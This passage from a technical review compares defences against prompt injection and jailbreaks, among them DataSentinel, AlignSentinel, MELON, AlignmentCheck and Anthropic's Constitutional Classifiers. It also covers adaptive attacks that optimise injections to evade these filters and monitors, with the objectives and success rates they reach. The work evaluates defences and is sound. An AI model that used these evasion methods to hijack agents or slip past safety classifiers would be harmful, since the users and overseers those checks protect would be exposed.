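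With an ordinary model as the detector, this test wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean texts and missed up to 21% of attacks that an algorithm had optimised. Liu and colleagues improved it by making the detection model easier to hijack, so that even a weak injection would make it forget the key. Their training minimises

−mean ℓ(k, g(s‖x_c)) + β · mean ℓ(k, g(s‖x_t)).

Here g is the detection model, k the key, s the test instruction, x_c a contaminated text and x_t a clean one. The symbol ‖ joins two texts, and the loss ℓ is small when the output is close to the key. The first term falls when the model fails the test on contaminated text, and the second falls when it passes on clean text. The weight β is 1. Between rounds of training, an algorithm revises the injections so that the detection model still repeats the key while the application's model follows the attacker. The next round trains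 on these revised injections.

A model that resists injection would be a worse detector. Liu and colleagues tried two such models, StruQ and SecAlign, in the unmodified key test, and the models missed 99% and 95% of optimised attacks. About 5% and 4% of the missed texts still hijacked the same model when it did its real task. Whether a model follows an injection depends on the rest of the prompt, so passing the key test doesn't prove that a text is safe.

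The main experiments used Mistral-7B as the detection model and Llama 3 8B as the application's model, on seven language tasks such as spam detection and summarisation. DataSentinel wrongly flagged at most 1% of clean texts in any task and missed at most 7% of injections across nine kinds of attack. A check took 1.6 seconds, while the application's model took 15.3 seconds to run. A much smaller detection model cut the checking time to 0.7 seconds with almost the same accuracy.

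Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew everything about the detector except the key. The detector missed at most 6% of attacks for six of the seven tasks, but it missed 87% when both the application's task and the attacker's were sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text, such as a film review, is positive). In that case the attacker doesn't need an instruction, because a few planted words can change the review's classification.

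DataSentinel never receives the user's request. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may flag harmless instructions and suggest adding context such as the chat history. In the AlignSentinel tests, which two of DataSentinel's developers helped run, DataSentinel's false positive rate on tool outputs ranged from 0% to 48% across eight subject areas, and it missed between 0% and 31% of injections. The original tests found a near-zero false positive rate, but they used short items such as text messages and news sentences, which are unlike the mail and tool data that agents handle. DataSentinel might well flag the restaurant's email whatever the employee had asked for.

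### AlignSentinel: instructions that fit the task

AlignSentinel adds the user's request as an input and sorts texts into three classes: texts with misaligned instructions, which are meant to override the task; texts with aligned instructions, which are consistent with the task; and non-instruction texts, which only supply information. The filter needs to block only the misaligned class.

The classifier works from attention scores, the numbers that determine how strongly a language model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. The application runs the request and the email through an open model. For every pair of an email token and a request token, it collects the scores from every layer and attention head (parallel units that each compute their own scores). Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 1,024 scores per pair. A small neural network processes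 each pair's scores separately, and the detector averages the results to predict one of the three classes. A version that needs less computation averages the raw scores first and loses some detail. Attention from misaligned text to the user's request is typically weaker, and the network learns this and subtler patterns.

A 1,000-token email and a 20-token request produce 20,000 token pairs. The bigger obstacle is that commercial models behind an API don't normally expose their attention scores, so a developer who uses one would have to run a second, open model alongside it.

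Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write a benchmark with ten agents in each of eight subject areas, then trained their detector on eight agents from each area and tested it on the other two. With Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, the more detailed version of the detector wrongly flagged 0% of clean tool outputs and missed at most 1% of injections in every area. A summary in the same paper gives slightly higher averages of 1% for false positives and 2% for missed injections. On an older benchmark, OpenPromptInjection, the same version wrongly flagged 0% to 6% of clean texts and missed up to 5% of injections, depending on the underlying model.

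Jia and colleagues also trained a DeBERTa classifier on the same data but gave it only the tool output, without the user's request. It still made no errors in four of the eight areas, and across all eight it wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless outputs and missed at most 17% of injections. Much of the benchmark can therefore be solved from wording alone, which raises a doubt about the main result. In the printed examples, an aligned instruction is a tip such as trying a coupon at the checkout, while a misaligned one might propose a resale scam, so a classifier may be able to tell them apart without seeing the request. GPT-4o also wrote the misaligned outputs in a separate step from the harmless ones, which could leave differences in style. A test closer to the restaurant example would pair one text with two requests and require a different answer for each.

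The evidence for comparing text with a higher-priority instruction is stronger when the attacker is the user and that instruction is the system prompt. In this setting, GPT-4o wrote constraints that either agreed with the system prompt or contradicted it. The DeBERTa classifier wrongly flagged up to 25% of harmless prompts and missed up to 72% of hostile ones, while both versions of AlignSentinel kept each error rate at or below 1%.

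The adaptive test used OpenPromptInjection and three underlying models. An algorithm revised each injection over 50 steps to make the model give the attacker's answer and to lower the detector's confidence that the text was misaligned.

| Underlying model | False positive rate | Missed before revision | Missed after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3% | 0% | 5% | 48% | 20% |
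| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 0% | 8% | 41% | 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 9% | 0% | 5% | 49% | 19% |

The attack success rates are for a model without the detector. Jia and colleagues conclude that an attacker can evade the detector slightly more often only by making the attack much weaker. But their optimiser may just be poor, since it started with working attacks and made them less than half as effective while gaining little evasion. Their formula for it also has a sign that would raise the detector's confidence instead of lowering it. This may be a slip in the notation, since the text describes the aim correctly. Either way, the test is weak evidence that AlignSentinel would withstand a determined attacker.

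### MELON: running the agent without the request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the idea that if an agent would do something even without the user's request, the request is probably not the cause. Let u be the request, h the agent's earlier actions and o the tool outputs so far. After a successful injection,

P(next action | u, h, o) ≈ P(next action | o).

In a harmless run, they expect the left side to be much larger than the right, because the action depends on the user's request.

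When the agent proposes a tool call, MELON holds it back and runs the model again on the same tool outputs, replacing the user's request with a neutral one to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. An ordinary invoice gives the model nothing to carry out, so it makes no tool call, but an invoice with an injection may lead it to call the send-mail tool. MELON caches the calls from all these masked runs, because the real agent may work on the user's task for several steps before it starts on the attacker's. It then converts each call into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stops the agent if a proposed call's similarity to any cached call is above 0.8. For emails it compares only the recipients, since two runs are likely to word the message differently.

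The masked runs roughly double the cost of model calls. They can run in parallel with the agent, so most of the extra delay comes from computing the embeddings.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo's 629 security cases with four kinds of attack:

| Agent model | Attack success without MELON | Attack success with MELON | Harmless tasks completed without MELON | Harmless tasks completed with MELON |
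|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 0.2% | 80.4% | 68.0% |
| o3-mini | 15.8% | 1.0% | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 1.3% | 74.9% | 63.9% |

The MELON paper doesn't report a false negative rate, but with GPT-4o, MELON reduced the number of successful attacks to about 1.5% of the number without it. MELON also lets the agent continue when an injection is present but has no effect. A GPT-4o judge that scanned the tool outputs reduced the attack success rate to 1.3%, but it ended the task whenever it detected an injection. Agents therefore completed only 20.8% of user tasks under attack, compared with 58.8% with MELON.

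Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 48 of them, the attacker's goal needed no tool call, such as getting the agent's reply to urge the user to make an expensive purchase. In ten others, the agent reused information it had already fetched in the real run but fetched it again in the masked run, so the tool calls didn't match. In the remaining eight, the agent invented information or a tool.

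The paper's title calls the defence "provable". The proof covers a version that averages n masked runs with different neutral prompts, and it bounds the false positive rate by exp(−2n(θ − μ)²), where θ is the threshold and μ is the average similarity in harmless runs. With θ = 0.5, μ = 0.3 and 100 runs, the bound is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. The bound assumes that the runs make independent errors, which is unlikely when the same model processes the same email each time. Doing 100 masked runs per step would also take a lot of compute. A matching bound for missed attacks requires the average similarity under attack to stay above the threshold, but an attacker would try to push it below.

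With GPT-4o, MELON wrongly flagged nine of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, a false positive rate of 9.28%. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions stored elsewhere, such as the items on an online to-do list.

### AlignmentCheck: auditing the agent's reasoning

Chennabasappa and colleagues recommend AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall, for the subtler injections outside Prompt Guard 2's scope. It gives a large model the user's stated goal and a record of the agent's work so far, including its reasoning, plans and tool calls. A prompt with a few worked examples instructs the model to look for steps that depart from the goal. If it finds one, LlamaFirewall stops the agent before the next action. An obvious case would be an agent that is asked for a summary but plans to search for confidential messages.

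This approach needs no training, but it adds calls to a large model throughout the task. Chennabasappa and colleagues say the delay is significantly longer than Prompt Guard 2's, and they want to train smaller models to do the same work.

On Meta's own benchmark of 300 harmless and 300 malicious scenarios, AlignmentCheck detected over 80% of attacks with a false positive rate below 4%, using Llama 3.3 70B or Llama 4 Maverick. On the recorded AgentDojo runs that Meta also used for Prompt Guard 2, AlignmentCheck with Llama 4 Maverick reduced attack success from 17.6% to 2.9%, and adding Prompt Guard 2 reduced it to 1.75%. But AlignmentCheck alone also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 47.7% to 43.1%. Because the runs were recorded, this whole loss comes from false alarms on tasks that the agent had completed correctly. AlignmentCheck wrongly flagged almost 10% of those tasks,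 which is similar to MELON's rate and well above the rate of under 4% on Meta's own benchmark.

Agents also stray from the user's request when nobody is attacking them. *AgentTracer* (2026) applied a similar comparison to 394 steps from 100 recorded runs without injections and labelled 38 steps as misaligned. A manual review confirmed that 25 of these deviated from the request. The other 13 were false alarms, or 3.52% of the 369 legitimate steps. A deviation on its own is therefore weak evidence of an attack. *AgentTracer* attributes a harmful action to an injection only if it can trace a path from outside content to that action.

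### Separating the goal from the framing

A related design predicts what a prompt is meant to achieve separately from how the writer presents it. SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, the abstract of a conference talk by Rajesh Khanna Bolloju, describes a classifier with three outputs: whether the prompt is harmful, its underlying goal, and the framing that disguises the goal. A request for help stealing a password might be framed as a scene in a novel or as a training exercise for security staff, but the goal in both cases is theft.

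A classifier trained with a single label for harm may learn to associate fiction itself with attacks. Separate labels for goal and framing let the developer train it on the same goal in many framings, and on the same framing with harmless goals. Bolloju's team started without a collection of attacks, so they generated prompts from a grid of goals and framings and used an automated judge to check the labels. After deployment, attacking agents search for prompts that the classifier misses. The team retrains it on the confirmed failures, including harmless prompts that it wrongly blocked, and releases a new version only if detection doesn't fall and false positives stay within a set limit. The abstract gives no error rates, so it is unclear how much the separate labels help.

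For the email assistant, the goal of the sentence about the guest list is to obtain the list, which is not harmful in itself. The filter therefore has to compare the predicted goal with the employee's request.

### "Deal with my inbox"

Comparing text or actions with the user's task only works if the task is specific enough to rule something out. "Summarise my inbox" rules out sending mail. "Deal with my inbox" could include replying, paying, forwarding and deleting, and the user is deliberately letting the content of the emails determine which.

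This breaks the assumption behind MELON. If the employee wants the assistant to do whatever the mail calls for, the next action depends mostly on the mail even in a harmless run, so the two probabilities in Zhu and colleagues' formula are close whether or not there is an attack. The nine false alarms are cases of this kind. The other designs should also have trouble, in different ways. The verdicts below follow from how the detectors work, and only the one on MELON has experimental support.

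| Detector | Restaurant asks for the guest list | Stranger asks for the guest list |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | May raise an alarm, whatever the request | May raise an alarm, whatever the request |
| AlignSentinel | Probably passes | May pass, because answering mail fits the task |
| MELON | Stops the reply | Stops the reply |
| AlignmentCheck | Probably passes | Depends on whether the judge finds the sender suspicious |

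Zhu and colleagues argue that their nine false alarms are real security risks, because the user is letting unverified outside text control the agent. They have a point, since anyone who can edit the to-do list can command the agent. But people will keep making such requests because they use the assistant to delegate work, and they will probably switch off a detector that blocks every email asking for something. The published error rates measure little of this problem, because the requests in these benchmarks are mostly specific, such as finding current discount coupons for one brand of shoes.

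An application can make the task more specific by having the assistant list the actions it proposes before it acts, such as replying to the restaurant and filing the invoice. Once the employee approves the list, the detector could use it as the task for comparison. However, the assistant has to process the hostile email to write the list, so the list may include the attacker's action, and a busy employee may approve it without looking closely. Fixed rules on tool arguments, such as a ban on sending documents to new addresses, don't depend on interpreting the request.

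### When the judge reads the attack

A large model that judges an email is no better at separating instructions from data than the assistant is, so the email can influence the verdict, for example by claiming that the user has already approved the action. In Meta's AgentDojo test, AlignmentCheck processed only the agent's own messages, which kept the raw email away from the judge. But an agent misled by an injection may describe the attacker's action in its reasoning as a sensible part of the task, and the judge then has to assess that description.

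Keeping the hostile text away from the judge can remove information needed to identify an attack, as *Just Ask Jev* (2026) found with a judge model called Jev. In one test, it used Tensor Trust, a game in which an attacker tries to make a model grant access without the correct code. When Jev judged the model's output without the attacker's input, it ranked cases well, with an area under the curve of 0.953, but it couldn't determine whether a message granting access was wrong, because that depended on what the attacker had typed. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are right, was only 0.095 at a threshold of 0.5. Including the attacker's input raised the F1 score to 0.716 but lowered the area under the curve by 0.038, which *Just Ask Jev* attributes to the hostile text influencing the judge.

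The drop is small, but the attackers in Tensor Trust were trying to manipulate the model that guarded the code, and an email written to manipulate the judge could have a larger effect. The same dilemma applies to the email assistant. A judge that receives only the employee's request and the proposed reply is harder to manipulate, but it may be unable to tell whether the guest list is going to the restaurant or to the stranger.

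## Classifiers that judge a whole conversation for jailbreaks

A jailbreak filter has three advantages over an injection filter. Any attack comes from the user, so the filter doesn't have to work out whether an instruction came from the user or from a stranger's email. The developer can also specify the forbidden content in advance, because some content, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, is unacceptable whatever the user's task. Finally, the harm is in the answer, which the filter can inspect and withhold, whereas an injection can do harm through a tool call.

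The best-documented system of this kind comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) use one classifier to check prompts to Claude and another to check its answers. The classifiers target content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a domain.

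Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need correct answers at many steps to make a weapon. They illustrate this with a simple model in which each step succeeds 95% of the time with an unrestricted model's help. With the classifiers in place, they assume that the attacker gets a fully detailed answer 60% of the time. Otherwise the attacker gets a half-detailed answer, which gives a 50% chance of success. The average chance per step is then

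0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

Over 50 steps, the chance of completing the process falls from about 7.7% (0.95⁵⁰) to about 0.0002% (0.77⁵⁰). As Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, the size of this drop shouldn't be taken literally. The calculation treats steps as independent and ignores that a real person can ask again after a failure.

### From written rules to training data

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful side covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the controls on them. The harmless side is much longer and includes medicines, cleaning products, fermentation and school chemistry. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to help with those either, but they are outside this classifier's scope.

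A version of Claude without refusal training writes prompts for every category, then answers to those prompts. Another model discards accidental refusals. The developers then create more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also use a model to generate new attacks, and add ordinary harmless text from contractors. If testing reveals a gap, they can edit the rules and generate new data instead of collecting examples by hand.

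### Stopping an answer midway

The input classifier is a language model fine-tuned to score the whole prompt. Its training also includes prompts that try to set up a code between the user and Claude, because the output classifier might not recognise a harmful answer written in that code.

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still producing it, so the output classifier can't wait for the end. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the application stops the answer there. Training minimises

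λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁ … t_k)), summed over k from 1 to T.

Here t₁ … t_k are the first k tokens of a T-token answer, and y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The binary cross-entropy penalty, BCE, applies to the estimate after every token. Sharma and colleagues keep the ordinary penalty for next-token prediction errors, L_NTP, with weight λ to stabilise training.

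Once the application has stopped an answer, a lower score later can't restart it, so the decision to stop depends on the highest score so far. Training on that maximum from the beginning is unstable, because only the highest-scoring token contributes to learning. Sharma and colleagues therefore start by training on each token's score separately and gradually switch to the maximum.

They also checked whether the output classifier stops answers early enough by cutting off about 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts at the point where it would have stopped each one. In 117 cases (1.17%), the part already shown was still harmful. During human testing, a bug in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak until the team traced the result to this bug.

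### Human testers, automated attacks and a public challenge

In the human test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). A language model graded the prototype's answers against checklists built from an unrestricted model's answers.

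None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of the unrestricted model's answers. When the grading required detail similar to that model's, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports combined. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which would have made it useless as a product.

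Willison (2025) was disappointed that the target was a single universal jailbreak, since a partial one would also reveal worrying gaps. Partial jailbreaks help much less with a harmful task that takes 50 steps than with one where a single answer is enough.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, with a smaller underlying model, a longer list of harmless content and new thresholds. They tested it with automated attacks that used questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Refusals rose more for chemistry questions. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of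 running the model.

So the 4,720 hours and the low refusal rate come from different systems. Sharma and colleagues replayed some of the human testers' prompts against the improved method, and fewer succeeded than against the prototype, but the testers had written those prompts to beat the prototype.

Anthropic also ran a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It drew 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

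Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a would-be weapon maker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in real use it could update them after spotting a successful method. These are fair points, but a real attacker would also have more than a week.

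### Scoring the question and the answer together

The first system's two classifiers each process only half of the conversation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers exploited this with prompts and answers that looked harmless separately but were harmful together. Such disguises also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and to 32.3% with another. This limits their value to an attacker who needs accurate chemistry, but the difference between the two suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

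The new design replaces both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt first and then scores the answer together with the prompt as the model writes it. In human testing, this more than halved the rate at which attackers found high-risk vulnerabilities. An attack counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the unrestricted model's detail. The new design used 50% more compute than the previous system.

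Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute required with two-stage escalation. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. A flag at the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so many false alarms are acceptable at that stage.

### Probes on the model's own activations

The final version uses an even cheaper first stage. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum:

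z_t = w · ψ_t + b.

Here ψ_t contains the activations from every layer at token t, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A higher z_t means harm is more likely. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

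A probe can react to a single odd token, so training averages its scores over 16 tokens. The training labels pose another difficulty because they apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange may open innocently. If training penalised every position equally, the probe would learn to be suspicious of innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the penalty at each position by

exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_k / τ),

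where z̄_t is the averaged score, the sum runs over all positions k in the exchange, and τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Positions where the probe finds no sign of harm count for little, so an innocent opening does little damage to training. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a heavy penalty.

In use, the probe scores all exchanges and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The combination beat either one alone on recorded jailbreak attempts, probably because their mistakes are less similar than those of two separate classifiers.

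| System | Compute, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities found / attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last refusal rate, 0.05%, comes from a trial run in which the system scored a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It refused one query in 2,000, and fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the probe escalated. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0 and calls the refusal rate 87% lower than the original system's, which was 0.38% in 2025. The rate is only about a third lower than the 0.073% in the table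 for the team's own rebuilt version of the older design, and both intermediate designs refused less.

The saving in compute is large and convincing, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If attackers had found vulnerabilities in the final system at the first system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The testing programmes also differed in their questions and rewards. However, human testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours.

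According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly selection of research papers, Google DeepMind independently published a strikingly similar design in the same month as Anthropic.

### What outside testers have found since

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though with substantial effort. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and against the input classifier that OpenAI uses for GPT-5. The jailbreaks also worked on harmful biology questions that the institute had not used to develop them. If testers in one company's programme find no universal jailbreak, that is therefore only weak evidence that specialists can't find one.

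The classifiers may still make attacks much slower. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that the institute broke every system it tested, but that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies attributes the improvement to developers' work on safeguards, because more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

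A non-universal jailbreak can still have serious consequences. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its understanding was that officials had learned of a way past the safeguards. Anthropic called it a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

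The models returned on 1 July. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and doesn't predict how well the classifier would block new ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* adds that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's account of their view, and the reported technique had got past the old safeguards.

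### Why success with weapons chemistry does not carry over to injection

Weapons chemistry suits this approach unusually well. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need to produce a nerve agent, so a rule against helping with it can apply to every user and still block few legitimate requests. No general rule in the constitution works for the guest list, because the classifier has to allow sending it to the restaurant but block sending it to the stranger. The developer would need a new rule for each request the employee makes.

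False alarms are already a problem when the forbidden topic is close to ordinary work. Anthropic admits that the new Fable 5 classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company deliberately launched the model with a broad biology classifier, then spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to exempt harmless uses in detail. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside evaluators couldn't fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to a less capable model. Developers can describe the harmless uses in biology and coding more precisely, but that would not help with the two emails about the guest list.

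An injection also has to achieve much less than a weapons jailbreak. One short tool call can send a confidential message to the attacker, so errors don't accumulate over a long chain of steps. If the process in Sharma and colleagues' illustration had one step instead of 50, the classifiers would reduce the chance of success only from 95% to 77%. A disguise that makes a model worse at chemistry may barely affect its ability to send an email.

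The provider can also learn less from repeated alarms when the attack is a prompt injection rather than a jailbreak. Anthropic suggests investigating users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers, which makes sense when the user is the attacker. In an injection, the alarms come from the victim's account, and the attacker can send another message from a new address.

The engineering would transfer more easily than the rules. A probe that needs little compute could score every email and send the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. AlignSentinel already reuses a model's internal computations in a similar way. But each training example would need a label that takes the user's request into account.

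## How input filters perform against attackers who adapt

Most of the detection rates reported so far come from collections of attacks written before the test began. Such a rate measures how much of the collection a filter catches, but an attacker can choose which attacks to send. If a filter catches 99 of 100 known injections, an attacker who finds the one it misses can send only that one and get past the filter every time.

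Fixed collections of attacks also resemble the filters' training data too closely. Developers train filters on published attacks, and researchers use published attacks to test them, often from the same few templates. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write that many papers relied on such collections, including those on LlamaFirewall and MELON. They add that defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

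### How an adaptive test works

In an adaptive test, the tester plants an injection and runs the agent with the defence switched on. If the attack fails, the tester revises the more promising attempts and tries again until one succeeds or the budget runs out. The tester can be a person or a program. A program may use a language model to rewrite earlier attempts, train such a model by rewarding it for successful attacks, or adjust individual tokens using gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would change a model's output.

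How well a filter performs against an adaptive attacker depends heavily on what the attacker can observe, and also on how many queries they can make. An attacker with white-box access has the weights of both the agent's model and the filter, while one with less access may see only the filter's score or only the agent's final behaviour. Nasr and colleagues mention a gradient method that takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a string of 20 tokens. An attacker could not send that many emails to one employee unnoticed, but could run the queries privately on a copy of the model.

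Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure gains by trying again, since a 1% chance of success per independent attempt becomes about a 63% chance of at least one success over 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance and 299 for a 95% chance. A filter that halves the chance per attempt to 0.5% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to 39%, but the attacker can get back to 63% by sending 200 messages.

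The assumption that attempts are independent is rough. A classifier gives the same text the same score each time, so 100 copies of a blocked message amount to one attempt. Revised attempts can do much better than independent ones. At BrowseSafe-Adapt's initial success rate of 4%, eight independent attempts would have a 28% chance of at least one success, far below the 78.9% achieved by revising attempts against the unprotected agent.

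### When the attacker can inspect the filter

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, gave the attacker white-box access to eight defences. Three of them were filters:

- a DeBERTa classifier from ProtectAI
- a language model that gave a yes-or-no verdict
- a perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model rates as very improbable, such as gibberish

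Four other defences changed the input by warning the model about injections, putting delimiters around tool outputs, repeating the user's request after those outputs, or paraphrasing outside text. The eighth trained the agent's model on examples of attacks it had resisted.

The 100 test cases came from InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections in tool outputs. Half aimed at direct harm, such as a payment, and half at stealing data. The agents used two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. For each case, an algorithm added a string of tokens to the injection and adjusted it to minimise

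α · L_attack + (1 − α) · L_detect.

L_attack is small when the agent is likely to call the attacker's tool, and L_detect is small when the filter is likely to pass the text. The parameter α sets the balance between them. Attacks on defences without a detector needed only L_attack or a variant of it.

Attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence on both agents. The ProtectAI classifier detected 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the revised ones aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent. The perplexity filter detected 65% of strings that the algorithm had optimised without accounting for the filter. When Zhan and colleagues switched to an algorithm that produces readable strings, the filter detected only 1%.

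The 50% figure somewhat overstates how badly the defences failed, because the added strings also make the agent's model more obedient. Without any defence, the Llama agent followed only 9% of the original injections. Zhan and colleagues therefore also compared strings optimised with and without the defence in mind:

| Defence and agent | Attack success, string ignores the defence | Attack success, string takes the defence into account |
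|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter, Llama | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing, Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing, Llama | 8% | 54% |

These differences are still large, and they come from the attacker adapting to the defence. But the attacker needed the weights of both models, which commercial providers don't publish. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defence alone, so their results don't show how well several filters would work together.

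### When the attacker gets only scores or outcomes

Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 defences, using against each the attack they thought most likely to work. They assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how efficiently.

| Type of defence | Defence | Attack success after adaptation |
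|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO (jailbreaks) | 98% |
| Training of the main model | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | ProtectAI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Tests with hidden information | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
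| | DataSentinel | Every case tested |

The tests used different tasks and benchmarks, so the table does not rank the defences, but it contradicts the low rates originally reported for most of them. MetaSecAlign, for instance, had let through 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

After each attempt against the four filters, the attacker received the filter's verdict and confidence score. The score helps the attacker by showing whether a failed revision came closer to passing. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes and contained no explicit command to disregard the user. A filter that examines such a note without context could catch it only by also flagging many harmless notes. PIGuard did better than the others, but its 71% is still a poor result for a defence.

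MELON reruns the agent with a neutral prompt in place of the user's request, and was supposed to be harder to evade because the attacker doesn't know that prompt. Zhu and colleagues had measured an attack success rate of 1.3% with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model. Nasr and colleagues reached 76% with the same model, although their search program had no information about MELON. The program kept finding injections that worked in the original run but not in the rerun. When it was given a full description of MELON, it targeted this difference, and the rate rose to 95%.

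DataSentinel's developers had already found a weakness when the application's task and the attacker's task were both sentiment analysis. Nasr and colleagues showed that the defence can also fail when the tasks differ. They turned requests for sentiment analysis into spam detection, and requests for spam detection into sentiment analysis. The hijacked model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model without the defence.

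More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. Participants got past every defence they faced, often with little feedback, and produced 123 successful injections against the filters' strictest setting. In the subset of scenarios that allowed a direct comparison, the search program succeeded in 69% and the participants in 100%. A scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, so the 100% doesn't show how a typical attacker would do.

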